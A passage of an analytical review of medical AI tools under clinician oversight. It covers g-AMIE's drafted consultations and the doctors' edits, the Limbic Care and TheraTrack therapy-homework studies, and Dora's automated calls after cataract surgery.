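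| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| "Red flag" questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis right | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps covered | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Overseeing doctor approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
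| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The 90% figure for withholding individual advice depends on one rater per case and on an unclear definition of what that means. Raters found no consultation in which g-AMIE definitely gave individual advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure readings would be helpful, which would hardly worry a clinic.

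The comparison with clinicians is less informative than it looks, because none of them had trained for this way of working, and doctors in particular are used to telling patients what they think. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) warns that the study probably underestimates clinicians significantly. The format also matters. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes Google's later test of a successor in simulated video calls. Expert physicians did better than that system overall, especially at spotting red flags, where g-AMIE had beaten less experienced clinicians.

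g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 49 of the 60 cases, and the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on its list in 55. Its plans, however, contained fewer than two fifths of the steps in the answer key. (The researchers used Gemini to compare both with the key.) A doctor with two minutes to review one of these cases should probably spend most of that time on the plan.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and consulting by text is slow, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller. The doctors asked for a follow-up in 4 of the 60 cases. If each took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%.

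In a smaller pilot, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the content, but they still had to verify everything and did not report significant time savings. Checking a short report may take almost as long as writing one.

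### What the doctors' edits did

Raters scored the list of diagnoses before and after the overseeing doctor's edits. For g-AMIE's cases, the edited list was better in 4, worse in 13 and no different in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven among 17 changes would happen about one time in 20. The evidence that the edits did harm is therefore weak, but they also showed no sign of the improvement one would hope for from an experienced doctor. Edits also tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up advice better.

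Raters judged the doctor's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Of the other half, they thought four cases had too little information to send the message, and they faulted the doctor's editing in 26. A rater who faulted the editing could have meant either that the doctor should have left the draft alone or that he should have changed more. A clinic would want to know how many cases were of each kind, because telling doctors to edit more would help with the second mistake but worsen the first.

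The ratings of the whole process are closer to what a patient would care about. Raters were to call the process "poor" if the doctor failed to correct a clinically significant error or made the wrong decision, and "fair" if the doctor corrected such an error. They rated 12 of g-AMIE's 60 cases poor or worse. The 68.3% reported for overall quality presumably counts the cases rated good or excellent, which would leave seven rated fair. That would mean the doctors corrected the problem in 7 of the 19 cases where something went wrong. The same arithmetic gives 18 of 39 for the early-career doctors' cases and 19 of 34 for the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. A rate of 7 in 19 is not reassuring, though the numbers are too small to show that g-AMIE's errors were harder to catch.

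Anchoring seems a more likely explanation than automation bias, because these doctors did not know when they were reading an AI's work, though some may have guessed from the length of the notes. Anchoring needs only a plausible first answer, whoever wrote it. In a real clinic, the doctor would know that the draft came from an AI with a good record, and complacency could add to the problem.

In one of the study's examples, a doctor makes one valuable correction and misses another. A 47-year-old woman has burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE reads back its summary and asks whether it has missed anything, she mentions that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE calls this important, tells her that a doctor will review the information, and ends the chat. In its draft message, it proposes an urgent endoscopy and an acid-reducing drug. The overseeing doctor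 adds that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returns, or if she has severe pain or blood in her stool.

That warning is the contingency plan that SOAP leaves out. Adding this kind of escalation was a common edit in all three groups, so it would make sense to require a section in the draft on what the patient should do if she gets worse. But the woman also said she takes ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The draft tells her to avoid spicy food and alcohol, but neither the draft nor the doctor's addition tells her to stop the ibuprofen.

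The case also shows why a system that holds advice for a doctor's review needs a way to escalate emergencies. g-AMIE isn't allowed to recommend a referral or treatment, so it can't tell a woman who may be bleeding to go to hospital. A fixed emergency notice and an immediate alert to whoever is on duty would solve most of that problem without letting the AI improvise.

The overseeing doctors consistently corrected one kind of error, details of the conversation that g-AMIE got wrong, so giving them the transcript was worthwhile. g-AMIE made such errors at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 21% for the early-career doctors and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, it left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and then treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

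### Why the edits helped so little

One explanation is that the drafts left the doctors little to improve. g-AMIE's top diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, and edits improved its list in 4 cases. The early-career doctors' top diagnosis was wrong in 28 cases, and edits improved their list in 12. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had 22 wrong and 10 improved. This comparison is rough because it mixes two ways of scoring, but the rate of improvement per mistake looks fairly similar. A list that already has the top rating can only get worse, which would account for some of the 13 that did.

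Other research fits this explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes randomized trials in which doctors working with an AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. Doctors often do benefit from the AI's help. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time unaided and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. Their plans moved up a quality tier in 51 of 200 scenarios and down in 6. These results show that the AI helped the doctors, but not that the doctors improved on the AI's recommendations, which is what a clinic needs when it pays for oversight.

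Doctors can improve on an AI's diagnosis and plan only if they are right on some of the cases the AI gets wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this the deciding condition for any second reader. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 urgent care visits at a virtual clinic in Los Angeles, where an AI interviewed each patient by chat and proposed a diagnosis and plan before a doctor saw the patient on video. Experienced doctors rated the AI's proposal optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctor's decision optimal in 67.1%. Both were optimal in 58.3%, so at least one was optimal in 85.9%. These figures suggest that doctors who overruled the AI only when they were right could have raised the share of optimal decisions about nine percentage points above the AI's own, though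 replacing its optimal proposals with worse ones would have lowered that share.

The AI's proposal was rated better in 20.8% of these visits and the doctor's decision in 11.3%, which suggests that the g-AMIE result was not just a product of artificial scenarios. But the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and some of them worked for K Health, which makes the system and paid for the study. The analysis also left out 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. Doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody knows how often they looked at it.

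A second possible explanation is that the doctors were doing an unfamiliar job without training and with too few options. The researchers interviewed seven of them afterwards, and they described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing all at once. They wanted the screen to state whether the case belonged in an emergency department or a primary care office, and they wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. In the Los Angeles clinic, doctors did better than the AI when a patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, but a doctor who has only a transcript can't hear such a change.

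Raters using the answer key may also have given no credit for useful edits. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, watched nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations. An invented patient has no local hospital, so a rater with an answer key might treat such a change as neutral or even as a mistake. Sharma and colleagues also tried letting doctors tell the AI what to change instead of editing the text themselves. This took less effort but introduced errors, so it is not a simple way to relieve the strain that g-AMIE's overseers described.

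Each explanation predicts something different, and the experiments to separate them would not be hard to run:

- Doctors could write down their own diagnosis from the transcript before they see the AI's. If they are wrong on the same cases as the AI, they have little to add. If they start out right and then switch to the AI's wrong answer, the problem is anchoring, and the screen should hide the diagnosis at first.
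- Some doctors could get training and a phone line to the patient. If their edits start to help, the unfamiliar task was to blame.
- Researchers could follow real patients and compare both the draft and the approved version with the diagnosis that emerges weeks later, much as Brodeur and colleagues did with AMIE's list in Boston. Edits that looked useless against an answer key might prove their worth.

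Several raters should also score each case, because with a single rating, some of the 17 changes in quality may only reflect a rater's inconsistency. Planting known errors in the drafts, as has been done with drafted replies to patients, would let researchers measure missed errors directly.

AMIE "remains a research system", according to Google, but the US company Akido already uses a similar arrangement with real patients. A medical assistant or community health worker sees the patient and follows prompts from the company's ScopeAI software, which then produces a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of its reasons, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. A licensed provider must approve every recommendation, and one provider can oversee a team of assistants. Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native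 Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, reports an expansion across 100 clinics and other services with a million patients. Unlike g-AMIE, an assistant in the room can take a patient's blood pressure and notice that they look ill. But the provider must still review the software's recommendations, and g-AMIE's overseers found that kind of review very tiring.

### How long the note should be

g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes, and the overseeing doctors often shortened them. A typical cut removed the reasons for the list of diagnoses. The doctors complained in particular about the subjective section, which often came as one large paragraph, and asked for bullet points. Long notes probably also explain why g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the others.

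*PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a voice chatbot that prepares summaries for primary care visits, seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers without medical training acted out ten invented cases, producing 30 conversations, and ten physicians rated the summaries. The physicians rated longer summaries as more useful and more complete, with a correlation of 0.39 between length and each rating.

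The two findings are compatible because "long" means something different in each. PCP-Bot's median summary had 148 words, and half of the summaries had between 133 and 162, so the physicians were in effect favoring an extra 30 words in a very short text. A g-AMIE note, with its list of diagnoses and a reason for each, can run to several hundred words. Usefulness may well rise with length up to a point and then fall. A correlation of 0.39 also means that length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ratings, and what a summary includes presumably matters more. Each extra sentence also made more work for g-AMIE's overseers, who had to correct the text and take responsibility for it, than for PCP-Bot's physicians, who only had to rate it.

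Rao and colleagues also found that the more a patient talked, the less relevant physicians rated the summary. The g-AMIE researchers found no significant link between the length of its notes and their ratings. They suggest the notes may be long partly because g-AMIE asked about more. If so, a strict word limit could remove symptoms along with padding. A safer design would put the main complaint, the proposed action and any red flags at the top, with the rest a click away.

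What a doctor leaves in the note also affects people who read it later. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added AI-written notes to old hospital records and had other AI models summarize them. Tentative diagnoses that the record did not support passed into the new summaries. In a small check, a clinician found that 7 of 14 such diagnoses had carried over, and that 5 of the 7 seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Deleting a far-fetched diagnosis therefore has a benefit that would be missed by rating only today's message. But if the doctor deletes only the reasons, the edit may do harm, because the next reader sees "gastric cancer" on the list without the sentence explaining that it is unlikely.

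A short summary also makes it more important to check the transcript, which not every doctor will be able to read. In *Multilingual Evaluation of a Large Language Model-Based Primary Care Chatbot*, 31 bilingual people tried PCP-Bot in English and in a second language, and the summaries were always in English. Hindi worked as well as English, but in Spanish both the conversations and the summaries were significantly worse. A doctor who knows no Spanish would get the weaker summary and could not check it against what the patient said.

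## AI support between therapy sessions and what therapists see of it

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment for depression and anxiety, depends heavily on homework. A therapist might ask a client who dreads phone calls to ring a friend before the next session and write down what he was afraid would happen. Many clients never do their homework. Limbic Care, an app made by the London company Limbic, uses a chatbot to guide people through such exercises. NHS patients who chose to use it recovered much more often than those who didn't, but in a randomized trial without therapists it reduced symptoms no more than a digital workbook. Other researchers have built a dashboard that shows therapists what clients do between sessions, but therapists have so far tried it only with an invented client.

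### Limbic Care in NHS group therapy

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 244 patients in 11 CBT groups that began between October 2023 and January 2024. The groups were run by five NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression. They met online, usually for six sessions after an initial assessment. Therapists offered the AI support app at the first session. All patients had the same sessions, but the 150 who took up the app could do their homework with its chatbot, while the other 94 used worksheets on paper or as PDFs.

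The therapist picks the exercises, and the chatbot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4, turns them into a conversation. It might ask the client who dreads phone calls what he expects his friend to say and how often she has said it. Other software screens the conversation for signs of risk and for unsuitable replies.

App users did better on every measure:

| Outcome | App users compared with the others |
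| --- | --- |
| Share of sessions missed | 15 percentage points lower |
| Dropped out of therapy | 23 points lower |
| Reliable improvement | 21 points higher |
| Recovery | 25 points higher |
| Reliable recovery | 21 points higher |

Reliable improvement means a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, or at least 4 on the GAD-7, a 21-point anxiety questionnaire. Recovery means starting above the clinical threshold and finishing below it. Reliable recovery requires both reliable improvement and recovery.

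Patients chose whether to use the app, which could explain all of these differences even if the app had no effect. Patients who install a homework app at the first session are probably keener on homework, better organized or more hopeful about therapy than those who don't, and such patients are also more likely to attend sessions and finish treatment. Habicht and colleagues adjusted for initial symptoms, gender and sexual orientation, but not for motivation.

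An invented example shows how much sorting it would take to produce the observed gap of 23 points. Suppose that keen patients drop out 10% of the time and reluctant ones 60%, with or without the app. If 80% of app users and 34% of the others are keen, then 20% of app users and 43% of the others drop out. With groups of this size, about four in five keen patients and one in three reluctant ones would have had to accept the app. That is strong sorting, but it is not absurd for an offer of extra help with homework.

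The way therapists offered the app could have added to the gap. Patients who skipped the first session may never have heard the offer, which would have put some likely dropouts in the worksheet group from the start. Therapists who were better at persuading patients to use the app may also have been better at keeping them in therapy, and the analysis did not adjust for which of the 11 groups a patient was in.

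Habicht and colleagues also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app attended more sessions, with a correlation of 0.46. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a patient who leaves after two weeks has only two weeks to complete exercises. The correlations between completed exercises and improvement were much weaker, at around 0.2, so exercises account for less than 5% of the variation in improvement.

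The share of the 150 who were active on the app also fell quickly, from 79% in the first week to 19% by the sixth. Thirty-two of them never completed a single exercise or reading. If the app caused the whole 25-point difference in recovery and did nothing for those 32, it must have raised recovery by about 32 points among the other 118. That would be a remarkably large effect for a homework aid, given that everyone was getting the same therapy.

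The paper puts the app's value at £228 per patient by multiplying the 21-percentage-point gain in reliable recovery by the NHS's cost of £1,087 per reliable recovery. It acknowledges that this attributes the whole gain to the app, an assumption that a manager deciding whether to buy the app shouldn't make.

### The same app without a therapist

Limbic's researchers then ran a randomized trial, so participants did not choose whether they got the app. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 US adults online who had raised symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. Software randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same CBT material. Both groups worked on their own for six weeks. The researchers paid them for filling in weekly surveys but not for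 using the app or workbook.

Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. One in ten workbook users printed it out, so the comparison somewhat understates their effort. An hour is not much over six weeks, but the app clearly held people's attention better.

Symptoms improved no more with the app than with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, and depression scores fell by 2.7 with either. No group went without help, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

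The trial seems unlikely to have missed a difference in anxiety because it was too small. The researchers chose the sample size using data on 240 NHS patients, in which anxiety changed by 0.8 points more favourably among those who had chosen the app than among those who hadn't. In the trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in weekly change, multiplied by six weeks, runs from about 0.75 points in the workbook's favour to about 0.4 in the app's, which comes close to ruling out an advantage as large as the NHS patients'. For depression, the interval reaches 0.9 points in the app's favour, so the result is less decisive.

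McFadyen and colleagues also found that anxiety fell faster among people who did more of the app's "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and then suggests an exercise for it. But those people chose to do the sessions, so the comparison has the same weakness as the NHS study.

About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported an adverse event, such as an infection or stress at work, but none was serious. That is reassuring for people with mild or moderate symptoms. The trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, so it can't show how the app performs when a client is in danger.

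### How much the therapist contributes

The two studies together may not be enough to conclude that the app works when a therapist is involved, though McFadyen and colleagues lean towards that view. They suggest that patients may need human guidance towards the parts of the app that help. This explanation is plausible because NHS therapists chose exercises for their patients, while people in the trial followed a preset course.

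To test the idea, one would need four average improvements, and would combine them like this:

(app with therapist − workbook with therapist) − (app alone − workbook alone)

In the randomized trial, the app's effect without a therapist was close to zero. The NHS study should show its effect with a therapist, but patients' choices biased the result by an unknown amount. If those choices explain the whole NHS result, the app adds nothing with or without a therapist. In that case, the therapist could still matter a great deal to the patient but would not affect whether the app is useful.

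The participants in the two studies also differed in ways unrelated to therapists. The NHS patients had sought treatment and belonged to a group that met regularly, whereas the people in the trial had answered an advertisement on a paid survey site. Either difference could affect how seriously someone takes an exercise about phoning a friend.

A trial that randomly assigns people already in therapy would settle much of this. UC Irvine has registered one (NCT07225192) for 204 people in individual therapy for anxiety or depression, though it tests general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not Limbic Care. According to the copy of the registry entry at Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks trials, it compares a group that adds a chatbot to its usual therapy with a group that continues as before, using anxiety and depression scores at four and eight weeks.

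According to its entry, the trial was to run from November 2025 to the start of January 2026, which left barely enough time for eight weeks of follow-up even if everyone joined on the first day. In May 2026 the university still listed the trial as not yet accepting patients, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The control group gets nothing in place of the chatbot, so even if the chatbot group did better, a workbook might have helped them just as much.

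### What the app passed to therapists

In the NHS study, therapists passed information to the app by assigning exercises. Habicht and colleagues don't describe the app passing any back. Limbic may have given therapists more than the paper mentions, but as the paper describes it, a therapist would learn how the phone call went only if the client brought it up in front of the group. Paper worksheets work in roughly the same way, so patients were no worse off than with those, but the chatbot had collected a good deal that might have been useful to the therapist.

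Habicht and colleagues write that Limbic's research team monitored the conversations and used them to improve the software. Even if the client's own therapist had not read why he dreads phoning his friend, a stranger at the company might have.

The lack of a report to the therapist matters most in a crisis. In the version that McFadyen and colleagues tested, the app redirects a user who shows signs of crisis to crisis services. That is reasonable for someone without a therapist, but a client who has one might be in crisis on Tuesday and arrive at Friday's session without the therapist knowing, unless the app also alerts somebody at the clinic. Therabot, a therapy chatbot, is designed for that kind of human attention, with clinicians checking its messages after it sends them.

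Grow Therapy (2026), a US company that provides therapy through a network of clinicians, reports that nearly 80,000 clients have used "coach", its chatbot for practising skills between sessions, while "remaining connected to their provider". This could mean that the therapist reads every conversation, gets a summary, or simply still sees the client every week. A clinic choosing such a product should ask what the therapist sees. The company also reports more than a million AI summaries of sessions that therapists can share with clients, a handoff in the opposite direction, from therapist to client.

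### What therapists want to know

In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 licensed therapists who assign homework. All of them relied on what clients told them in the session, 14 also used paper worksheets, and only five used an app or website.

The therapists described three main problems. Information was scattered across emails, PDFs and notes, reviewing it all took too long, and they could not tell why homework was missing. The client who dreads phone calls may have forgotten his worksheet, or he may have been too frightened to pick up the phone, and a therapist would respond differently to each. An assistant could help by logging his attempts. If he opened the exercise three times and stopped at the same question each time, fear would be a more likely explanation than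 forgetfulness.

When Wang and colleagues asked which features would help, ten therapists chose changes in the client's condition over time and ten chose the client's own insights. Only five chose completion rates, and four chose time spent on exercises. These last two are the easiest for an app to count, and the Limbic studies mostly report similar measures of use. But a system that sent therapists a weekly count of completed tasks would not give most of them what they asked for.

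The details that therapists ask clients to record make a good starting list for a handoff in therapy. This is how they might look for the phone call:

- Feelings before and after. His anxiety was 8 out of 10 before he dialled and 5 afterwards.
- Thoughts. He was sure that his friend would be annoyed with him for not calling sooner.
- Situation. It was Sunday evening, he was alone, and he had put it off since Thursday.
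- What he did. He hung up after two rings, then tried again and talked for ten minutes.
- What he learned. She was pleased to hear from him, and the waiting was worse than the call.

None of the hospital formats would collect this. SBAR has a section for the sender's assessment, but therapy sessions are often about the client's own interpretation, and a neat assessment from software could interfere with that.

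### TheraTrack

After the survey, Wang and colleagues built TheraTrack, a dashboard for reviewing homework. Three therapists advised them every week. Therapists choose what the dashboard displays. One panel charts the time a client spent on each task, how well the client thought it went, and the client's mood before and after. Other panels show questionnaire scores and, if the client agrees, sleep and heart rate from a wearable device. A language model (GPT-4o) writes a summary in which each claim links to the diary entry or worksheet behind it. Therapists can also ask a chatbot questions, such as whether a worry has come up before. The chatbot shows the relevant entries before it gives an explanation.

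Fourteen therapists with one to 26 years of experience each tried the dashboard in a single session. They explored a simulated client's record for 15 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then gave an interview. Eleven strongly agreed that the summaries helped reduce their workload, and seven were strongly enthusiastic about using the dashboard long term.

Wang and colleagues conclude that TheraTrack reduced therapists' cognitive load, but the study doesn't establish that. The therapists gave their opinions of a new tool after a few minutes with a tidy, invented record, and nobody reviewed a similar record without the tool for comparison. The study is more useful for showing how the therapists used the dashboard.

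Several therapists started with the charts, then read the summary for an explanation of what they had noticed, such as a week of bad sleep. One said that the charts "shape the lens" through which she read the summary. This order is better than starting with the summary because the therapist forms her own question before reading the AI's answer, though charts can mislead too. Another therapist liked being able to see that a client had repeated the same negative thought for six months, which is easy to miss in weekly conversations.

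The therapists worried about bringing this information into the session. A client may arrive wanting to talk about an argument he had that morning, while the therapist has prepared to discuss his homework. One therapist said she would show clients a chart of sleep and mood but would not want them to read the AI's summary. Others feared that charts of unfinished homework would make clients ashamed, and such shame can keep someone from coming back to therapy.

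Therapists with more than three years of practice mainly valued the speed, while newer ones liked the reassurance of a second opinion. One therapist thought newer colleagues would be most likely to accept a well-organized summary as true. The groups are too small to show whether that happens.

### Summaries with links to the client's words

The links matter because they make the summary easy to check. A therapist who reads that a client is "avoiding social contact" can click through and find that he missed one party because he had flu. Some of the 14 checked in this way. One compared the summary with the detailed thought records, and another wanted to ask the chatbot what information it had based each connection on.

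Other therapists trusted the summary because they could have checked it. For one, it was enough that the client's raw data came with it. Wang and colleagues report that these therapists found it hard to imagine the system making things up. But a link backs up a claim only if the linked entry supports it, and someone has to click to find out. Links could increase automation complacency if they make therapists feel safe enough not to click.

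Links let a therapist check what the summary includes, but not what it leaves out. Suppose the client writes nine diary entries, eight about phone calls and one about drinking a bottle of wine to get to sleep. A summary about phone calls could link every sentence to a real entry and still omit the wine. To discover the omission, the therapist would have to read all nine entries, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

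Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a summary with links can omit context. They suggest showing how much of the evidence each claim is based on and flagging missing or conflicting information. A simpler addition would be to show the therapist one or two randomly chosen entries that the summary didn't use. With nine short entries, it might be best to show the entries instead of a summary.

A study in heart disease prevention gives an idea of where convenience could lead. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals reviewed a year of invented data on exercise, sleep, sitting time and blood pressure, and adjusted each patient's exercise plan. They had AI summaries beside the charts for three patients and only the charts for three others. Afterwards they tried a chat interface that answered questions and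 drew charts on request.

Many participants read the summary first and then checked it against the charts. One said that if she already knew the summary, her eyes would be "more focused on confirming it". This saves effort, but it resembles anchoring, because people who look for confirmation usually find it. One participant would consider skipping the raw data altogether when using the chat interface, according to the researchers' paraphrase.

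Relying on the summaries can be reasonable if the tool is accurate, and this one was accurate on simple figures. The averages in its summaries differed from the true values by about 4% on average, and typically by less than half a percent. Its interpretations were less reliable. One participant noticed that a summary had assigned a patient to a stage of high blood pressure when the readings were below the cut-off. A reader who skipped the data could not have noticed the error. Pakianathan and colleagues did not plant errors, so their study can't show how often a professional would miss one.

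The summaries also saved less effort than participants thought. On a standard 100-point workload questionnaire, participants scored about three points lower with summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were about as confident in their plans with summaries as without. Those who trusted a summary more were more confident in the plan they made with it, which is dangerous when the summary is wrong.

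A therapy diary is harder to summarize than blood pressure readings, because there is no true average to check the summary against. Two careful therapists could disagree about what a week of entries means.

### Where therapists draw the line

Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 practising therapists in the United States for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. The therapists were willing to use AI where they could steer it and correct the result, for example to draft a worksheet or translate a breathing exercise. One trusted his note-taking software because he could delete the transcript, and would stop trusting it if the company charged for deletion. Another said "I rely on people" for working out what is wrong with a client.

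Choosing which of nine diary entries to mention in a summary is part of working out what is wrong with a client. Yet the therapists who tried TheraTrack considered its summaries safe, and one described it as just giving "the summary of their homework". Because a summary looks like paperwork, therapists may check it less carefully than they would a suggested diagnosis, even though it could influence the session almost as much.

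Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) found a similar boundary in a larger survey, reported in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*. They analysed comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries. The professionals broadly accepted AI for documents and teaching materials and rejected it for therapy itself. Of the ways clients use AI, they considered support between sessions the most defensible, because it can be available when no therapist is. The comments came from an optional box in a survey of volunteers, so they can't show how common these views are.

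Several of the professionals also blamed chatbots for delays in seeking help, and one attributed a hospital admission partly to a client's reliance on AI. These are clinicians' impressions of individual cases, and nobody can say what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are still a reason for therapists to ask clients about their chatbot use. One therapist interviewed by Kuang and colleagues suggested asking at the first appointment, as one would ask about social media.

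### What clients agree to share

Patients who used Limbic Care accepted the app's privacy policy and agreed that the company could use their anonymized data for audits and research. NHS rules for clinical audits required no further consent for the study. Letting the company use anonymized data is different from letting a therapist read the conversations, and a patient could reasonably want either without the other.

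The therapists in the TheraTrack study thought that clients should decide how much to put into the system and should know when AI is analysing it. One pointed out that anything the system stores is a therapy record and needs the same protection. Wang and colleagues recommend that clients opt in and be able to restrict or delete sensitive entries. The study did not include clients' views, which is a serious gap because it concerns their diaries.

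Consent to "sharing with your therapist" doesn't specify whether the therapist receives the whole conversation, a summary, or only the entries the client selects. The client can't know what he has agreed to share in a summary unless he sees it, even though a summary may sound like the most private option. AMIE, the Google system tested in Boston, read its summary back to patients and invited corrections before any clinician saw it. A therapy app could do the same and also let the client remove a sentence. The therapist would then get an incomplete account, but therapists have always worked from incomplete accounts.

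Clients also need to know when someone will read what they share. TheraTrack's summaries can include a section for risk alerts, but therapists expected to open the dashboard mainly when preparing for a session. A client who writes on Tuesday that he wants to die might assume that his therapist knows by Wednesday, but she may not see the alert until she prepares for Friday's session. A therapist with access to a client's diary isn't responsible for monitoring it unless the clinic gives her that responsibility and the time to do it. An urgent alert should go to someone on duty, who acknowledges it, and clients should know in advance which statements will be passed on regardless of what else they choose to share.

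### Whether clients write less when a therapist reads

Some people value a chatbot because no one they know is reading what they tell it. Habicht and colleagues gave Limbic Care to 113 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression, outside any therapy, and asked what they had gained from it. One enjoyed talking to an AI "who doesn't judge your feelings". Another was glad of "someone to be completely honest with" and also felt more able to talk to a doctor and partner about low mood, so privacy with the chatbot seems to have helped this person open up to others.

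Kuang and colleagues heard something similar from therapists whose clients had talked to ChatGPT on their own. One said the conversations helped clients organize their thoughts and feel more comfortable talking in the session. Another thought a client might take blunt advice, such as to apologize to a roommate, more easily from a computer than from a therapist. In these accounts, the client controlled what reached the therapist. A client who knew his therapist would read every word might not tell the chatbot that he started the argument with his roommate, and the chatbot would then give worse advice.

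A client who knows that his therapist will read an entry may hold things back, but he may also put more effort into it or use it to raise something he can't say aloud. For example, he might mention drinking in Saturday's diary entry and hope that she asks about it at Friday's session. A therapist can't tell from her own experience which is more common, because she doesn't know what her clients have left out.

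An experiment could test whether what therapists can see affects what clients bring up. Researchers would randomly assign clients who use the same chatbot to one of three arrangements: the therapist sees nothing, the therapist sees everything, or the client approves a summary before it goes to the therapist. They would then compare how often clients in each group bring up difficult subjects, such as alcohol, suicidal thoughts or dissatisfaction with the therapist. Diary tools would suit this experiment well. One example is MindfulDiary, a research prototype that, according to Wang and colleagues, prompts people to reflect each day and highlights recurring themes.

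Clients in the private group would still know that the researchers might read what they write, so counting it would not be enough. The researchers could also use a confidential questionnaire at the end to ask everyone whether they had held anything back from the chatbot, and whether they had later told their therapist. The second question is more important because sharing still works if clients write less when the therapist can read it but tell her more in the session. If they hold back in both places, the therapist knows less about them, even though she has more information on her dashboard.

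## Automated phone calls after cataract surgery and the cost of false alarms

Dora, an automated system made by the Oxford company Ufonia, phones people after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and picks out those who need a clinician. Hospitals do a lot of cataract surgery and most patients recover without trouble, which makes these calls well suited to automation but also means that many alerts will be about patients who are fine. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) describes Dora's first seven months of routine use at each of two NHS hospital trusts. Dora raised an alert in 37% of completed calls, and about one alert in six was real.

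### The call and the decision rule

Dora calls patients on an ordinary phone about three weeks after the operation. Once the patient confirms their identity, it asks about redness, pain, vision, new floaters (specks that drift across the sight) and flashing lights. The last two can be signs of a detaching retina. According to *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (2021), patients can also ask questions, such as when to drive, swim or stop using eye drops.

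*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dora handles patients' answers. A classifier sorts each answer into a preset category, such as "red eye" or "poor vision", and gives a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. It then classifies each symptom as absent, present but not clinically significant, clinically significant, or unclear.

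Fixed rules then assign each patient one of two outcomes. The outcome is "potential concerns" if the patient reports even one significant symptom, if an answer is missing, or if the patient asks a question that Dora can't answer. Otherwise, it is "no concerns".

The hospital receives a report with a summary of the conversation and the outcome. A clinician reads it, phones patients with potential concerns within 48 hours, and discharges the others or lists them for surgery on the second eye. Patients also have instructions to ring the eye casualty department in an emergency, when two days would be too long to wait.

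### Dora compared with an ophthalmologist

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, tested the first version on 202 patients in Oxford and London. An ophthalmologist listened to each call live and could take over. Without seeing Dora's decision, the ophthalmologist also decided whether the patient needed a review. Dora completed 195 of the calls:

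| | Ophthalmologist wanted a review | Ophthalmologist would discharge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dora recommended a review | 60 | 18 |
| Dora recommended discharge | 4 | 113 |

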